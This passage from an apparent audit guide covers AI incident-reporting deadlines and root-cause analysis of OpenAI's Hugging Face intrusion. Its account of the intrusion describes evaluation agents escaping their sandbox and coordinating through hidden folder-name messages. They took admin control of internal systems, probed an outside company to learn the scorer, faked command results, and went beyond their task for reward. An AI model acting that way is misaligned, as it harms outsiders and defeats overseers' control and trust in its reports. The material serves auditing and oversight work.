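The table draws on New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the state's RAISE Act, and on Counsel Stack's copy of California's SB 53. It takes the time limits in the EU's Code of Practice from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Illinois row follows the bill as the state Senate passed it, and the signed law has the same time limits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

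| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not defined |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, as under Article 55 | European AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
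| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The provider, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident |
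| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" |

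The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply. For most of the listed uses, that means December 2, 2027, the date *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives for a related duty.

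All three states have a second, shorter deadline. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident. That authority may not be the office that receives ordinary reports, so the auditor may need to look for two separate notices.

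The states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
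- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU instead defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list, although the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious ones. A developer that has signed the Code might therefore have to decide whether to report a breach that the AI Act does not clearly cover.

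Near misses don't trigger a reporting deadline in the EU. But a developer that signed the Code must fully reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its systemic risks are no longer acceptable, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). A company that doesn't log near misses could therefore fail to do a required reassessment even if it meets every reporting deadline.

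The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would displace state rules on incident reporting and give frontier developers 72 hours to report. It would also cover unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, even if no harm resulted. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Auditors should apply the state laws unless a federal law displaces them.

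### When a company "knows"

A company could claim that it learned of an incident when a monitor raised the first alert, when an engineer had good reason to believe the alert was real, or when a committee formally classified the event. These moments can be more than a week apart.

The Illinois law clearly uses the second. New York's mentions both a formal determination and a reasonable belief, without specifying which applies if they fall on different days. The safe reading is that whichever comes first applies. If a company could always wait for its own determination, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect.

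California's word "discovering" is less clear. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets the California law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. Under that reading, a company could finish investigating before the reporting period begins, so a slow investigation would push back the deadline.

European data-protection law has the best-developed guidance on this problem, because since 2018 it has required companies to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that hears of a possible breach may investigate briefly to find out whether one occurred, and it may not yet count as aware while it does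 so. But the investigation should begin promptly, and the company can't delay its report until it knows everything about the breach. For example, if an employee loses a USB stick with unencrypted customer data, the 72 hours start when the company realises that the stick is missing, even if it never finds out whether anyone read the data.

In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 for reporting a breach too late and documenting it poorly. A fault in the Android app had made some users' private posts public. Staff at Twitter's US parent, which processed data for the Irish company, had recognised by January 3, 2019 that the fault might be a breach of personal data, but they did not follow their own procedure or bring in the data protection officer. The Irish company, which was responsible for reporting the breach, heard about it on January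 7 and reported it the next day.

The Irish company argued that its 72 hours to report began on January 7. The regulator decided that the company should have known about the incident by January 3 at the latest, so the report was due by January 6. The regulator held the company responsible for the delay in its internal hand-over.

Neither the guidance nor the decision binds the AI Office or a US state, and regulators may interpret the AI laws differently. Still, an AI developer would be unwise to rely on the date when its lawyers first heard of an incident. If an observation like the one OpenAI's internal team made in late May concerns a reportable event, a regulator could reason as the Irish one did and count the reporting deadline from when the team made the observation, even if the company's incident leaders hear about it much later.

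### A 72-hour example

Suppose a monitor raises an alert at 09:00 on March 1. An engineer confirms at 15:00 on March 3 that an agent caused a reportable incident. The incident committee grades it at 11:00 on March 9, and the company files its report at 10:00 on March 11. The table shows whether the report is on time under three time limits.

| Clock starts with | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
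| The alert, March 1 at 09:00 | Late by 7 days 1 hour | Late by 5 days 1 hour | On time |
| The engineer's confirmation, March 3 at 15:00 | Late by 4 days 19 hours | Late by 2 days 19 hours | On time |
| The committee's grade, March 9 at 11:00 | On time | On time | On time |

The company meets California's 15-day deadline whichever starting point is used, but whether it meets a 72-hour deadline depends on when the clock starts. A process that works well in California may therefore fail in New York and Illinois, where the 72-hour limit applies from January 2027.

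Under the New York and Illinois laws, the latest defensible start for the reporting clock is when the engineer confirmed the incident. The clock may have started earlier, because an engineer can have a reasonable belief before being certain. If the engineer's notes from 10:00 on March 2 describe strong evidence that the agent caused the incident, the report was due by 10:00 on March 5 and was six days late. If false alarms are common, the alert alone would probably not start the clock, but leaving it unread for two days would still be an escalation problem.

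In this example, waiting for the committee adds nearly six days. If a committee meets once a week and engineers confirm incidents at random times, incidents wait three and a half days on average, which is already longer than 72 hours. The company needs someone who can file a report between meetings.

The first report shouldn't take long to write, and a developer that spends a week perfecting it has misunderstood its purpose. The three states require little more than the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. Under the Code, a developer can leave out information it doesn't yet have if it records what is missing.

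### Rebuilding the clock from source records

For each reported incident, the auditor can start from the timeline of hand-offs used in the tracing test rather than the dates in the report, because the person who wrote the report may have used the date when the legal team opened its file. The auditor should also mark on the timeline each point when someone could plausibly have known about the incident, and the evidence that person had at the time.

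The auditor then compares these moments with the event that starts the reporting period under each applicable law. One incident can start several reporting periods on different days. For example, a European employee may learn on Monday that an agent has damaged a customer's property, but engineers may not establish until Wednesday that the company's model was involved. The Code's reporting period would then start on Wednesday. If the agent also exposed personal data, the data-protection reporting period could already have started on Monday.

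The auditor should also confirm when the company filed the report by asking for the authority's receipt or the log of the online form. A draft saved at 09:58 does not prove that the company filed at 10:00. Where the law is unclear about when the notification period starts, the finding should list each plausible start time and whether the report would be on time under each, together with the company's own written interpretation. If that interpretation changes from one incident to the next, and always makes the report count as on time, the auditor should tell the board.

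### Testing decisions not to report

A company that reports almost nothing can still have a perfect record of punctual reports. The auditor should therefore list every event graded High or Critical that the company did not report to the authorities and ask why.

Suppose the register lists 30 such events for the year and the company reported two. Of the other 28, the legal team explained its decision properly in 19 cases, wrote only "not reportable" in six and wrote nothing in three. The nine unexplained decisions are already a finding, even if all were correct. A lawyer who has not seen the original decisions then reads the facts of all 28 events and considers four reportable. The company should review those four immediately, since it may still have to report them.

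A proper explanation addresses each part of the legal definition. The state laws set several conditions for deception, and a lawyer who doubts that one is met may never record an opinion on the others. If new facts later remove that doubt, nobody will know whether the event qualifies. The explanation should also name any missing fact that could change the decision and who will look for it.

New information can invalidate an earlier decision about whether to notify authorities. A company might reasonably decide on the first day that an agent's mistake injured nobody, then hear from a hospital on the tenth day that a patient was harmed. The auditor should choose several old decisions and check whether later entries in the register contradict them.

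When the definition is uncertain, reporting early has advantages. Under the Code, as Hennis quotes it, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The three states also exempt these reports from their public-records laws. But New York's office must consider passing them to the state's attorney general, and California's may share them with several parts of government, so a company's lawyers have some reason to be careful. This may justify careful wording, but not leaving the decision unrecorded.

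### Contractors and follow-up reports

A contractor's delay can use up the time allowed for notification before the developer learns of the incident. If an outside tester recognises an incident at 10:00 on Monday and tells the developer at 16:00 on Thursday, 78 hours have passed. The developer may argue that its own time limit starts on Thursday. The European data-protection guidance generally supports that view when an outside contractor is involved. The Twitter decision suggests that the argument is weaker between companies in the same group, or when the developer's own procedures caused the delay.

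The auditor should check that each contract requires notice of suspected incidents within a set number of hours and names a contact who answers at weekends. The auditor can send a harmless test message on a Friday evening to measure how long a warning takes to reach the person who decides whether to notify authorities. The auditor should also run this test between the developer's US and European companies.

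First reports often contain mistakes because staff write them before they understand the event. In all three states, a developer "may" file an amended report, so the law does not clearly require a correction. The Code is stricter and requires a developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The auditor should compare the latest report with the register. If the report still lists one affected organisation and the register lists four, the authority has the wrong number.

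According to act legal, a report under the Code must also include any patterns from the company's monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as near-miss data. A developer that reports a break-in on time but leaves out three earlier attempts by the same kind of agent could still mislead the AI Office. The developer may not know about those attempts if staff never logged them.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

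State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a similar but more cautious conclusion about the California, New York and Illinois laws. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois were not yet in force, so the conclusion about those states is hypothetical.

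Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena consider each of its conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving their developer. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. To Arnold and Llerena, the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, seems the hardest to meet because the intrusion was far from causing mass injury or huge property damage.

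Their argument is convincing on the facts they had, although the last condition is debatable. Agents that cooperate to escape a test and break into another company's servers arguably do demonstrate a greater risk of something much worse. Arnold and Llerena wrote before OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. An auditor should check whether OpenAI's lawyers reconsidered their decision after the investigation established what the agents did and wrote.

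Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition because a company may need a full investigation to find out whether deception occurred, although reporting is meant to give the authorities such information. The definition could also delay notification, because the 72 hours run from a reasonable belief that an event qualifies. If a company needs to investigate for a month to form that belief, the 72 hours could start a month after the event.

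In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code supports the first claim, because it explicitly sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's notification is weaker evidence that the intrusion was reportable, since a company may report an event as a precaution.

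The main counterargument is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. Exempting such an escape would be odd, because the people outside the test never agreed to take part, and the harm to them is the same as if the model had been released. But the wording could be read that way, and lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether the Act needs updating.

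If the Code's five-day limit applied and ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, a report would have been due by July 25. An auditor would compare that deadline with the date the AI Office received the report.

An auditor should also ask about the takeover of Artifactory. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. If OpenAI knew by then that its agents were responsible, and if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by July 10, one day before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Both conditions are uncertain. A takeover of one internal system may not be serious enough, and the research exemption might apply more easily than it does to an attack on another company. But an auditor could reasonably expect a written decision on whether the takeover had to be reported.

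### The German wiki and RubyGems

The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is harder to fit into the EU definition. Hennis points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and agents' messages on a little-used site are far from serious harm to property. But he writes that the European Commission confirmed on September 7, 2026 that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

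Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, contradicts this and states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The two accounts may differ on what counts as a formal report, or one may be wrong. An internal auditor could settle the matter in minutes by asking for the AI Office's acknowledgement. If OpenAI did file a report, the auditor would also need its date to judge whether it was on time, given that the agents had begun using the wiki in May.

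Euractiv's article is mainly about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not sent a formal incident report.

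OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt by them to exploit security flaws. If that is correct, the event was probably not a serious incident. Even a failed attack might not qualify, because the EU definition requires actual harm. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the EU's rules but acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be. The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

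OpenAI's statement that it "could not confirm" an attack could mean that its staff read complete logs and found no attempt, or that the relevant logs no longer exist. Only the first would support a decision not to report. An auditor should find out which logs OpenAI examined, whether they covered all the agents that used the registry, and whether anyone at the company knew about the activity before the researchers published.

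### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI found out 54 days later, on August 11. The deadlines in the table would not help an Australian official who wanted to know what had happened, because they apply to reports to authorities in the EU and three US states.

Under Australian privacy law, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data it holds must take reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. Here, that duty would fall mainly on the portal's operator. But the operator could not assess an intrusion it had not noticed, so any delay in telling it would also delay its response and its users' chance to protect themselves.

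An auditor should measure the time taken to notify the affected organisation separately, starting from August 11, and look for the first message to the Australian government and the reply. The auditor should report the 54 days before August 11 in a finding about detection and the time after it in a finding about notification. If the company combined the two periods, it could blame the whole delay on the difficulty of finding the intrusion.

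Developers need their own time limit for warning affected organisations, because the law may not set one. A developer could promise to warn any organisation whose systems its agents have entered, and to do so within 24 hours of having good evidence of the intrusion, even if it doesn't yet know what the agents did there. The auditor can then test this promise as it would a legal deadline. The promise would also cover intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, which needed to replace its stolen credentials quickly.

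### Enforcement in the EU

On August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. On August 29, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

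Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

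If the answers to these requests are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to meet the AI Act's reporting duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to use all of these powers, including fines and removing models from the market.

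A company can also be fined for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If asked how many incidents happened, a developer with a capture rate of 40% might give the number in its register and believe it was accurate. Before the company sends the answer, its internal auditors should check how the number was produced and whether the answer mentions that the register may have missed some events.

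## Judging root-cause analyses and confirming fixes

A root-cause analysis is an investigation of why an event was possible. It should lead to corrective actions, which are changes that stop the event from recurring. An auditor checks whether the investigators found the important causes, then whether the corrective actions exist and work. These are separate checks because a company can explain an incident well but never finish the fix, or fix the wrong cause.

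IT service managers similarly separate incident management, which gets a service running again as quickly as possible, from problem management, which finds and removes the underlying cause of one or more incidents. An engineer who restarts a crashed server can close the incident ticket, but the problem ticket stays open until someone has dealt with the cause of the crash. If an AI developer uses one ticket for both jobs, staff may close it once the service is running again.

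### What a good analysis contains

A medical review, *How to perform a root cause analysis*, describes the aim as finding out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Investigators read documents, interview the people involved, and plan how to measure whether the fix works.

Take the invented case of the password in a shared folder, where the duty manager let the runs continue all weekend. A good analysis would contain four things:

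- Evidence, such as logs of which runs opened the file and the manager's messages from that night.
- Contributing conditions. For example, separate runs shared a folder, and the password never expired.
- Organisational causes. Perhaps senior staff had criticised the manager for stopping a run in the spring.
- Actions tied to causes. Separate folders deal with the sharing, but they do nothing about the manager's fear of criticism.

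The auditor checks that every cause has an action and that every action addresses a cause. Any cause with no action needs a written explanation. If an action addresses none of the causes, it may be something the team already wanted to do.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* gives five rules for describing causes, one of which requires investigators to explain what led to a human error. Under this rule, "The engineer misjudged the alert" would not be an acceptable root cause of OpenAI's decision on June 27, 2026 to let its hacking evaluation continue. The investigators would have to find out why letting it continue seemed reasonable.

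### Ranking fixes by strength

RCA2 stands for "root cause analyses and actions". The name includes "actions" because an investigation prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) ranks actions higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The hospital examples below come from the toolkit, and the AI examples are illustrations.

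| Strength | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct device | A run that cannot start if its environment can reach the internet |
| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery | A checklist before restarting an evaluation |
| Weaker | Training on equipment that is hard to use | Training staff to recognise messages between agents |

Every cause should have at least one strong or intermediate action, with a named person responsible and a completion date. Weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. If a senior leader rejects an action, the team records why and chooses a replacement if one is needed.

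The ranking needs some adjustment for AI, because a fix can also depend on whether the model complies. A written instruction to stay inside the test environment is more like a hospital policy than a tube that fits only one device. It may still help a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, its hacking test. But if 600 of 30,000 runs would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six, and six runs caused all three incidents that Anthropic found in its July search.

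### How well the method works in hospitals

Most hospital root-cause analyses contain few strong recommendations. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues examined all 227 analyses of the most serious events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015 (*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, 2018). Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. No strong recommendation appeared in 72% of the analyses. The most common recommendations were to review a policy or document and to train staff.

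In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) report similar results. They applied much the same ranking to 300 investigations from three Australian states and rated 6% of the elements in the recommendations as strong. Almost every report stated that the investigators had looked at the whole system, yet 47% of the causes they identified concerned individual people and only 19% the organisation. In 23% of the investigations, they identified no contributing factor. An auditor at an AI developer should therefore count the organisational causes in a report rather than rely on its description of the method.

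Both studies measured how strong the recommendations looked on paper, not whether they prevented harm, and evidence on that is scarce. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 articles on hospital investigations and found that none had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one article, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, and none as having made things worse, though they may have been judging their own work. In another, similar incidents kept happening despite repeated investigations. An investigator interviewed for *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* compared the work to a "revolving wheel".

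*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) argues that the method's name encourages a search for a single cause, that teams study one event in one organisation at a time, and that hospitals rarely check whether the fixes worked. A review of mental health investigations, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, also reports the criticism that the method assumes a linear chain of causes. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit that assumption, because it resulted from a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, a shared package store and warnings that led to no action. Removing any one of these might have prevented the intrusion or made it much smaller.

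One reply is that root cause analysis can work if organisations investigate fewer events and investigate them properly. Patient Safety Learning's *Root cause analysis* describes British safety teams as "drowning" in reports. In 2018 there were nearly 62,500 incidents of at least moderate harm, most of which would have required an analysis. England's 2022 Patient Safety Incident Response Framework lets each organisation plan which events to investigate in depth and review the others more lightly, though some deaths still require a full investigation. Hibbert and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations spend less time repeatedly investigating similar incidents and more time studying them together.

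This approach suits AI developers, whose agents can produce the same fault in thousands of runs. But it also lets managers avoid awkward investigations. The auditor should ask for the written rule that decides which events get a full analysis, then check some of the events that did not get one.

### OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6

OpenAI's responders rebuilt Artifactory, the shared package store, but agents had a new message board there by July 8. The scoring sheet below gives each cause a 2 if the repair removed it, a 1 if the repair reduced it and a 0 if the repair left it in place. The facts come from OpenAI, but the list of causes and the scores are judgements.

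| Cause | Repair | What happened next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw let agents turn an ordinary credential into administrator access | Blocked the vulnerable routes and removed the shared credential from new runs | Agents regained administrator access only on July 13, through a different flaw | 2 |
| Agents could reach the internet through Artifactory | Restricted the requests agents could send | Three attempts failed on July 6, but agents got out on July 8 | 1 |
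| Runs meant to be separate shared one store | None that separated them, though the rebuild erased old messages | Agents wrote new messages in folder names | 0 |
| Some evaluation tasks were impossible | None reported | Most tasks discussed on the new board were ones no model had solved | 0 |
| Training had rewarded agents for going beyond their task | None reported | The same research model drove the intrusion | 0 |
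| Leaders of the response did not know about the message board | None reported | Evaluations resumed on July 7 | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 12, though an auditor who divided the causes differently would get a different number. The zeros are more useful than the total. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI's responders for the zero on training, which the company investigated later. But responders already knew on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, so OpenAI had the information it needed to separate the runs.

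Closing the known holes within a day was a reasonable emergency response, but resuming at full scale was a mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI then started several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agent runs. The earliest run the investigators reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents reached the internet three hours later.

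A small, closely watched trial would have been safer, provided it ran long enough. The agent that started the main new message board began using folder names as messages seven hours after it created its first folder, so a one-hour trial could have ended before this behavior appeared.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

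The investigators traced messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and checked what they could. This was a serious weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues report that it often sided with the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

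They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to generate the "flags", pieces of text that serve as proof of a successful hack. The agents did not submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

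About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases the investigators noticed were small tests. OpenAI saw no agent alter the logs its monitors read, but a log that accurately records a faked result still doesn't show what the agent did. This is another reason to compare transcripts with server records.

The investigators also found that many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The investigators don't know why. Until OpenAI can explain why the agents stopped, nobody should credit a safeguard with limiting the attack.

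The investigation could not explain OpenAI's response to the early warnings. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period OpenAI set as July 7 to 13. The full report gives it as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The late-May observation falls outside both periods, and the June 27 alert falls only within the longer one. An earlier start date alone would not have helped, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test, and OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.

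OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack, and the scope excluded how its behaviour arose in training.

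### Comparing the causes

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on much of the explanation, including the roles of impossible tasks, long runs and the message board. They disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. This affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would help only if the agents were after solutions, while removing impossible tasks would help in either case.

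It is unclear how many tasks OpenAI would have to remove. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all its tasks are impossible to solve by the intended method. If they are right, models must have solved some of those tasks another way, and removing only the unsolved tasks would leave these in the test.

OpenAI's account is more detailed on training. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for doing so. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had been rewarding some of the behaviour that led to the intrusion, which fits poorly with its description of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", though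 the exact combination may have been rare. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Neither report fully explains the organisational causes, such as why the late-May observation went no further. An auditor should therefore treat the analysis as unfinished, even if its technical sections are thorough.

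In Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had left internet access open to the models, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through controls. A strong fix for the misconfiguration would be an automatic check that prevents a run from starting if the environment can reach an outside address.

That check would not address the models' behaviour, such as carrying on after noticing harm, or explain why nobody noticed the oldest incident for more than six months. The auditor should look for a separate action for each, and ask which company was responsible for confirming that the environment was sealed.

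In OpenAI's case too, researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Sealing the environment is still worth doing first, because it can protect outsiders while researchers work on the models.

### Which of OpenAI's changes were finished

The action plan in OpenAI's August report contains 21 measures, in six lists headed "Changes made". The wording suggests that only six of these measures were in place at the time. OpenAI describes the other 15 as under way, under development or planned. One of the six measures in place, round-the-clock paging of staff, also has an unfinished part.

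OpenAI discloses that some of the changes are unfinished by writing "is developing" and "will" in the descriptions, but a director who read only the headings could believe that all 21 existed. The auditor should give each change its own entry, with an owner, a date and a status of planned, installed or shown to work.

The *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, helps with the last two. The Commission distinguishes a process measure, which confirms that staff carried out an action, from an outcome measure, which shows whether the action worked. It requires at least one of them for each action. For a serious AI incident, the auditor should ask for both. The table lists suggested measures for OpenAI's plan.

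| Measure | Status in August | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run high-risk code in isolated virtual machines | In place | Settings from every cluster, with a list of exceptions | An agent told to escape fails to reach the host machine |
| Limit outside connections to approved destinations | Under way | Firewall rules and a list of all shared services | Testers fail to get out through any service on the list |
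| Monitor the reasoning and actions of all agents with tools | Expanding | Monitored runs as a share of all runs on the company's computers | Monitors catch planted events in newly added environments |
| Stop evaluations by type across the company | Under development | A working tool, and staff on every shift with access to it | An unannounced drill at night stops every run of that type |
| Define who may approve a restart | Planned | A finished document that names the roles | The next three restarts have approval from the right person |

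Control Room, OpenAI's later system for stopping jobs, may complete the fourth row, but the auditor would check whether it covers every job.

An agent got round OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20, 25 days after OpenAI published the plan. Nobody should therefore have marked the network problem as solved. The incident doesn't prove that the whole plan failed, because much of it was unfinished and the agent may have used a route that OpenAI had not yet closed. The auditor should find out whether that route was on OpenAI's list of work in August, which would show whether the work came too late or the analysis had missed a cause.

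### Checking again months later

A fix that works when tested can fail later, because AI developers constantly change their software. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a US association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting and 12 to 18 months of checks that staff are keeping to the plan. An AI developer should also repeat the test after any major change to the environment or the model, because a barrier that held against one model may fail against its successor.

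A lack of new incidents is weak evidence that a fix worked if there have been few runs since. Suppose agents broke out six times in 30,000 runs, or once in every 5,000, and the company then changed the environment. Even if the change did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no breakouts in the next 5,000 runs. The company would need about 15,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures assume that runs are independent, which they are not if agents can help one another, so the company may need many more. The auditor should count runs rather than weeks, because a company that has paused its evaluations will see no breakouts in them whether or not the fix worked.

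When an incident is rare, testing the fix deliberately is more practical than waiting to see whether the incident recurs. Testers can repeat the original attack, then try variations on it. At OpenAI, repeating the June attack on the rebuilt Artifactory would have shown that the old route to administrator access was closed, but only a variation would have revealed that agents could leave messages in folder names.

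Nuclear power has a well-developed model for this kind of checking. US rules require nuclear plant operators to correct conditions that could harm quality and, when a condition is significant, to find its cause and prevent a repeat. Each plant keeps a corrective-action programme, a central system for recording and fixing problems of all sizes. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors routinely read new entries, look for trends and follow selected problems through to the fix. Teams of inspectors also visit periodically to assess how well the plant finds, ranks and corrects problems.

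The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why trends in repairs matter. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. For years, staff had been cleaning boric acid off cooling equipment and replacing clogged filters. Each job restored the equipment, but nobody traced the repeated problems to the leak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors missed it too, so even a mature inspection system can fail.

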